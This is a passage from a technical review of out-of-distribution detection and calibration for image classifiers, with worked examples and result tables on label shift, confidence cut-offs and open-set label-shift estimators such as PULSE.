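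For OOD detection, even the correlation with calibration is unreliable. *VOLTA* (2026) compares its own method with others on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Two of the other methods had higher AUROCs than VOLTA (0.842 and 0.861) but were considerably worse calibrated, with ECEs above 0.04. When the unfamiliar inputs were random noise, all but two of the other methods fell far behind VOLTA. Those two estimate how common an input's features are, and both were very poorly calibrated on familiar images.

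Segmentation tests gave similar results. de Jorge and colleagues found that the networks that segmented images most accurately tended to be worse at detecting images from another domain. A small ResNet-18 detected them best. They also found that Mask2Former was best at detecting individual pixels from unknown classes, such as rickshaws and bridges, even though it was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes.

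The most direct evidence comes from changing calibration while keeping the rest of the model the same. Temperature scaling comes very close to this because it leaves the features and predicted classes unchanged. It improved detection slightly in the OpenOOD tests, by an amount that depended on the dataset, and had no effect on the two-class medical tasks. Huang's calibration penalty is a less exact test because it affects training, but it also failed to improve detection. These results suggest that source calibration alone will change AUROC only slightly, and not necessarily for the better.

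These results may not carry over to large pre-trained models. Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINOv2, which were pre-trained on very large collections of images. A class missing from ImageNet's labels may have appeared many times in such a collection, so the network's features could separate it from the known classes much better than those of a network trained only on ImageNet. Researchers would have to measure the effect of calibration again in that setting.

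### Fixed confidence cut-offs

Calibration should matter most when a system rejects every input whose confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. The AUROCs and FPR95s above do not measure this effect, because they depend only on how the inputs are ranked by confidence.

Ao and colleagues describe how underconfidence can create unnecessary work. Suppose a system sends all predictions with a confidence below 0.9 to a human expert. If a group of predictions has a confidence of 0.85 but is right 95% of the time, the expert has to check all of them. Raising their confidence to 0.95 would avoid this work. But if predictions on unfamiliar inputs also had a confidence of 0.85, the same correction could cause them to be accepted without review.

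Networks trained with outlier exposure (OE) are underconfident on familiar images. A cut-off of 0.9 that suits an ordinary network may therefore reject many familiar images after OE training, even though OE has improved the ranking of familiar images above unfamiliar ones. Rescaling the confidences or lowering the cut-off would accept more familiar images, but also more unfamiliar ones.

An experiment on fixed cut-offs should therefore report two comparisons. The first compares the shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs accepted at the same cut-off before and after calibration, which shows the effect on a user who leaves the cut-off alone. The second adjusts the cut-off after calibration so that the system accepts the same share of familiar inputs as before. If the system still accepts fewer unfamiliar inputs than before, calibration has improved the ranking at that point; otherwise, it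 has only moved the cut-off.

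## When class proportions change and unknown classes appear together

A label-shift estimator assumes that every target input belongs to a known class, and an OOD detector's cut-off assumes that the mix of known classes stays the same. In practice, both assumptions can fail at once. For example, an outbreak can change how common the known diseases are while a new disease is spreading. Inputs from the unknown class then distort the estimated class proportions, and the changed mix of known classes alters the detector's false-alarm rate.

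### How unknown inputs distort the estimated proportions

In the running example, a signal appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and 10% of target inputs are positive, so 26% show the signal. Now suppose that 20% of target inputs belong to neither class and all of them show the signal. The share of target inputs with the signal rises to $0.8 \times 0.26 + 0.2 = 40.8\%$. BBSE and MLLS with calibrated outputs then give the same estimate:

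$$\hat q = \frac{0.408 - 0.2}{0.8 - 0.2} = 34.7\%$$

The true proportion of positives among the known classes is still 10%. Calibrating the classifier on source data cannot fix this error, because the classifier's outputs and the error rates that BBSE uses are already correct on that data. As with other violations of label shift, the error does not show up in the fit.

If unknown inputs make up a share $u$ of the target and a fraction $a$ of them show the signal, the error is $u(a - 0.26)/0.6$. The error is zero if the unknown inputs show the signal as often as the known ones. If none of the unknown inputs show it, the estimate falls to 1.3%.

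The error carries over to individual predictions. After its output is corrected with the estimate of 34.7%, the classifier assigns inputs with the signal a 68% probability of being positive, but only 16% of them are.

One remedy is to remove the unknown inputs first. The MSP can't identify them here because it is 0.8 for every input. Suppose a separate detector removes 90% of the unknown inputs, but also 30% of the known inputs that show the signal. The signal then appears in 21.9% of the remaining inputs, and the estimate drops to 3.1%, which is now too low. Applying the same detector to the source data before measuring the error rates, and correcting for the share of each class it removes, raises the estimate to 14.3%. The remaining error comes from the unknown inputs that the detector missed.

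### How class proportions change the false-alarm rate

Some classes are harder to recognise than others, so more of their inputs fall below a confidence cut-off. Suppose a cut-off of 0.9 rejects 1% of inputs from an easy class and 9% from a hard one. If the classes are equally common, it rejects 5% of known inputs. With the same classifier, cut-off and inputs within each class, this rate rises to 8.2% if the hard class grows to 90% of the target data and falls to 1.8% if the easy class does.

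This can make unknown inputs seem to appear when there are none. Suppose the detector rejects 60% of unknown inputs, and it rejects 8.2% of a target that contains only known classes. If we assume a false-alarm rate of 5% and correct the count of rejections in the same way as BBSE, we estimate that $(0.082 - 0.05)/(0.6 - 0.05) = 5.8\%$ of the target is unknown.

In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured how much the false-alarm rate varies between classes. They set one cut-off on the maximum logit so that 95% of known inputs passed, then calculated the share of these that passed in each predicted class. They also tried a separate cut-off for each predicted class. The last two columns give the average share of OOD inputs that each approach missed.

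| Network | Lowest class pass rate | Highest class pass rate | OOD missed, one cut-off | OOD missed, class cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 91.2% | 97.5% | 39% | 42% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 83.8% | 100% | 73% | 71% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 75.9% | 100% | 33% | 35% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 72.9% | 100% | 57% | 65% |

In simulated label shifts on CIFAR-10, the overall false-alarm rate changed by only about one percentage point. Guarrera and colleagues point out that even a change this small can cause many extra false alarms when nearly all inputs are familiar, and that an attacker could cause more by flooding the system with inputs from a hard class.

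Class cut-offs kept the false-alarm rate nearly constant in their tests, but they need enough examples of every class. They are also only an approximate remedy, because label shift preserves the distribution of inputs within each *true* class but not within each predicted class. When a hard class becomes more common, its misclassified members make up a larger share of the inputs assigned to other classes, and these members tend to have low confidence.

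Correcting probabilities for label shift, even accurately, can also make an existing confidence cut-off unsuitable, because it changes which inputs the cut-off rejects. In the original running example, with no unknown inputs, the classifier's confidence is always 0.8, so every input passes a cut-off of 0.75. The correct adjustment for a target with 10% positives changes the confidence to 0.69 for inputs with the signal and 0.97 for those without it. The detector now rejects every input with the signal, which is 26% of the target, although all of these inputs belong to known classes.

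### Using class proportions in the OOD score

Unequal class sizes in the training data cause a related problem. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found that detectors tend to mistake inputs from rare classes for OOD inputs, and OOD inputs for members of common classes.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, trace part of the problem to an assumption behind the MSP. The MSP is lowest when all classes have equal probability, so it treats equal probabilities as the clearest sign of an OOD input. But if an input says nothing about which known class it belongs to, the right probabilities are the source class proportions. They therefore subtract the source proportion of each class before taking the maximum:

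$$\max_k \bigl(p_k - p_s(k)\bigr)$$

If 90% of the source images show cats and 10% show dogs, an uninformative image should get probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Its MSP of 0.9 makes it look familiar, but its new score is 0. A dog image with probabilities of 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog has a lower MSP of 0.7 but a higher new score of 0.6, so the new score reverses the ranking of the two images.

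For ODIN and the energy score, Jiang and colleagues instead multiply the score by a weight that falls as the predicted probabilities get closer to the source proportions. They tested both changes on a network trained on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, and averaged the results over four OOD datasets.

| Score | AUROC, original | AUROC, with source proportions | FPR95, original | FPR95, with source proportions |
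|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.600 | 0.607 | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| ODIN | 0.607 | 0.777 | 95.5% | 72.7% |
| Energy | 0.599 | 0.730 | 95.3% | 78.8% |

The subtraction barely helped the maximum softmax probability (MSP), while the weights greatly improved the other two scores. The theory describes the right probabilities for an uninformative input, but a network may not produce them for a real out-of-distribution image.

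If we correct the probabilities for label shift before computing the score, an uninformative input gets the *target* proportions, so we should subtract those. An error in the estimated proportions would then affect the OOD score too.

### Estimating known and unknown classes together

*Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) treats unknown inputs as one more class and estimates its share along with those of the known classes, a problem called open-set label shift. The method combines the classifier's probabilities $f_y(x)$ with a detector's output $h(x)$, the probability that an input belongs to one of the known classes. It doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it does need a set of reference inputs to represent the unknown class.

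The method assumes that label shift holds for the unknown class too, so the reference inputs must have the same distribution as the unknown inputs in the target. It also assumes at first that $f$ and $h$ both give true probabilities on a source that mixes known and reference inputs.

**Stage 1** finds the share of known inputs in that mixture, $\rho_s$. This share is not simply a count, because the user can collect any number of reference inputs. It is the share that the detector's probabilities imply. If the average of $h$ is $\mu_1$ on known source inputs and $\mu_0$ on reference inputs, then true probabilities must average to $\rho_s$ over the mixture:

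$$\rho_s = \rho_s\mu_1 + (1-\rho_s)\mu_0, \qquad \rho_s = \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_1+\mu_0}$$

With averages of 0.82 and 0.18, $\rho_s$ is 0.5. This resembles using the average prediction as the source proportions in MLLS.

**Stage 2** runs EM with the extra class. Each known class gets the probability $h(x)f_y(x)$, and the unknown class gets $1-h(x)$. If $q(y)$ is the proportion of class $y$ among known target inputs and $\rho_t$ is the share of the target that is known, the log-likelihood is

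$$\sum_i \log\left[\frac{\rho_t}{\rho_s}\,h(x_i)\sum_y \frac{q(y)}{p_s(y)}\,f_y(x_i) + \frac{1-\rho_t}{1-\rho_s}\bigl(1-h(x_i)\bigr)\right]$$

This is the MLLS likelihood with $K+1$ classes, so it is concave in the $K+1$ proportions and EM reaches a global maximum. A Dirichlet prior on the known classes, as in MAPLS, can stabilize the estimate.

**Stage 3** corrects the estimated known share in case $h$ is not a true probability. It relies on the same idea as soft BBSE. If the average of $h$ over the target is $\bar h$, then

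$$\rho_t = \frac{\bar h - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}$$

Ye and colleagues apply a correction based on this formula to EM's estimate of $\rho_t$. The formula does not need a calibrated detector, but it requires either that the detector's average output be the same on every known class or that the proportions of the known classes have not changed. The cut-off example above meets neither condition, and the formula gives the same false estimate of 5.8% unknown inputs.

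### What must be calibrated

EM now uses the whole vector of $K+1$ probabilities, so calibrating the classifier and the detector separately is not enough. In the contaminated target, 20% of inputs are unknown, and all of these show the signal. Suppose the detector looks only at a second feature, which appears in 90% of known inputs of either class and 10% of unknown ones, whether or not they show the signal. On an equal mixture of known and reference inputs, it outputs 0.9 when the feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent.

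Both models are calibrated. Among mixture inputs with a detector output of 0.9, 90% are known, and the classifier's probabilities are correct for known inputs. But even with unlimited data, EM estimates that 17% of known inputs are positive and 22% of all inputs are unknown, when the true figures are 10% and 20%. This is much better than 34.7% but still wrong, because the detector ignores the signal, which is itself evidence that an input is unknown.

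A detector that used both features would output 0.82 for inputs with both, 0.05 for inputs with only the signal, and 1 for inputs without the signal. The combined vector is then canonically calibrated on the mixture, and EM converges to the correct values.

Most OOD scores are not probabilities, so Ye and colleagues convert them. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they fit a logistic curve that separates source images from reference images, much like Platt scaling. For ImageNet-200, they use a cut-off that turns each score into 0 or 1. Their reference images are source images blended with random noise, so the converted scores are at best calibrated for noisy images, and real unknown images may look quite different.

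### How well the combined method works

Ye and colleagues tested several detectors on images from known and unknown classes. The table shows the average squared error in the shift weights when the largest known class is 100 times the size of the smallest. The unknown images come from "near" OOD datasets, as in the OpenOOD tests. The OpenMax detector models the typical features of each class.

| Dataset | Unknown images per known image | MLLS | Combined, maximum logit | Combined, OpenMax | Combined, ASH |
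|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.388 | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.452 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.359 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.366 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.100 | 0.415 | 0.511 | 0.541 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.081 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.077 | 0.198 |

When half the images were unknown, the combined method with the maximum logit or OpenMax did far better than MLLS. When unknown images were rare, the combined method had less room to improve on MLLS, and a poor detector made it worse. With ASH on CIFAR-10 and one unknown image per 100 known ones, the combined method's error was more than 100 times that of MLLS.

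The combined method worked less well on CIFAR-100 when there were many "far" OOD images. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, MLLS had an error of 9.86, while assuming no shift among the known classes gave an error of 1.41. The combined method reduced the error to 1.37 with the maximum logit and 2.34 with OpenMax, so it was at best slightly better than ignoring the shift.

Better estimates also improved classification accuracy only slightly. Correcting the predictions raised accuracy by up to 1.7 percentage points with OpenMax on CIFAR-100, and by no more than about 0.2 points with any detector on CIFAR-10.

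### Estimating the unknown share without reference inputs

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) earlier studied the same problem without reference inputs. The unlabelled target is then the only source of information about the unknown class, and it is not enough to determine the class proportions without further assumptions. In the running example, 40.8% of the target shows the signal. This could be because 10% of the known inputs are positive and 20% of the target is unknown, with all the unknown inputs showing the signal. It could also be because none of the known inputs are positive and 40% of the target is unknown, with 72% of the unknown inputs showing the signal.

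Garg and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is enough to determine the answer. The first is that every known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, known or unknown. The second is that unknown inputs never resemble known ones, and the known classes can be told apart. The running example meets neither condition.

Their method, PULSE, relies on the first condition:

1. Train a classifier on the source. For each class, find a high output above which nearly all inputs belong to that class. If 40% of source cats score above it but only 4% of all target inputs do, cats make up about 10% of the target.
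2. Rescale these estimates to add up to one, and resample the source to match. The source now imitates the known part of the target.
3. Train a second classifier to separate the resampled source from the unknown part of the target, alternating between estimating the unknown share and training. At each round, leave out the target inputs that look most like known ones, in proportion to the estimated known share.
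4. Multiply the second classifier's probability that an input is known by the first classifier's probabilities, corrected for label shift.

Subtracting the known shares found in the first step from one would in principle give the unknown share, but small errors add up over many classes. On CIFAR-100, a version of this approach that trained a separate classifier for each class gave an estimate of the unknown share that was off by 30 percentage points, compared with 8 for PULSE. On CIFAR-10, PULSE was off by less than one point.

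PULSE had the highest overall accuracy on all seven datasets, which included text, cell data and medical images. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 47.3% for the best competing method. But it did not always estimate the unknown share best. On CIFAR-100, a simple classifier trained to tell source from target data gave a closer estimate, which was off by 5 points.

Many competing methods reject inputs whose entropy or confidence crosses a fixed cut-off, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes as the usual approach to open-set label shift. Garg and colleagues argue that no single cut-off works for every dataset and every share of unknown inputs. PULSE first estimates this share, then uses it to decide how many inputs to treat as unknown.

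Calibration matters less in PULSE's first step than in MLLS, because that step depends only on how each class's outputs rank the inputs. But the final step multiplies probabilities, so miscalibration in either classifier can still make the predictions wrong.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, object that PULSE's conditions are hard to ensure in practice and fail even for normal distributions, which overlap everywhere. They allow overlap but restrict the shape of the unknown class. If $p_0(x)$ is the distribution of one known class, every other class, including the unknown one, must have the form

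$$p_k(x) = p_0(x)\,e^{\alpha_k + \beta_k^\top \phi(x)}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a chosen set of features, such as the last layer of a pre-trained network. Normal distributions with equal variances fit this form when $\phi(x) = x$. EM then estimates the class proportions and the parameters $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ together, refitting a logistic regression with an extra class at each iteration. The method also gives confidence intervals for the proportions, which PULSE does not. Its weakness is that nobody has labelled examples of the unknown class with which to check the assumed form.

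All these methods assume that inputs within each known class stay the same. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) considers a harder case, in which known classes change in appearance while new ones arrive, and reports that few adaptation methods account for both. An object from a known class photographed in fog may look as unusual as one from a new class, and the labelled source data no longer show what known classes look like in the target data.
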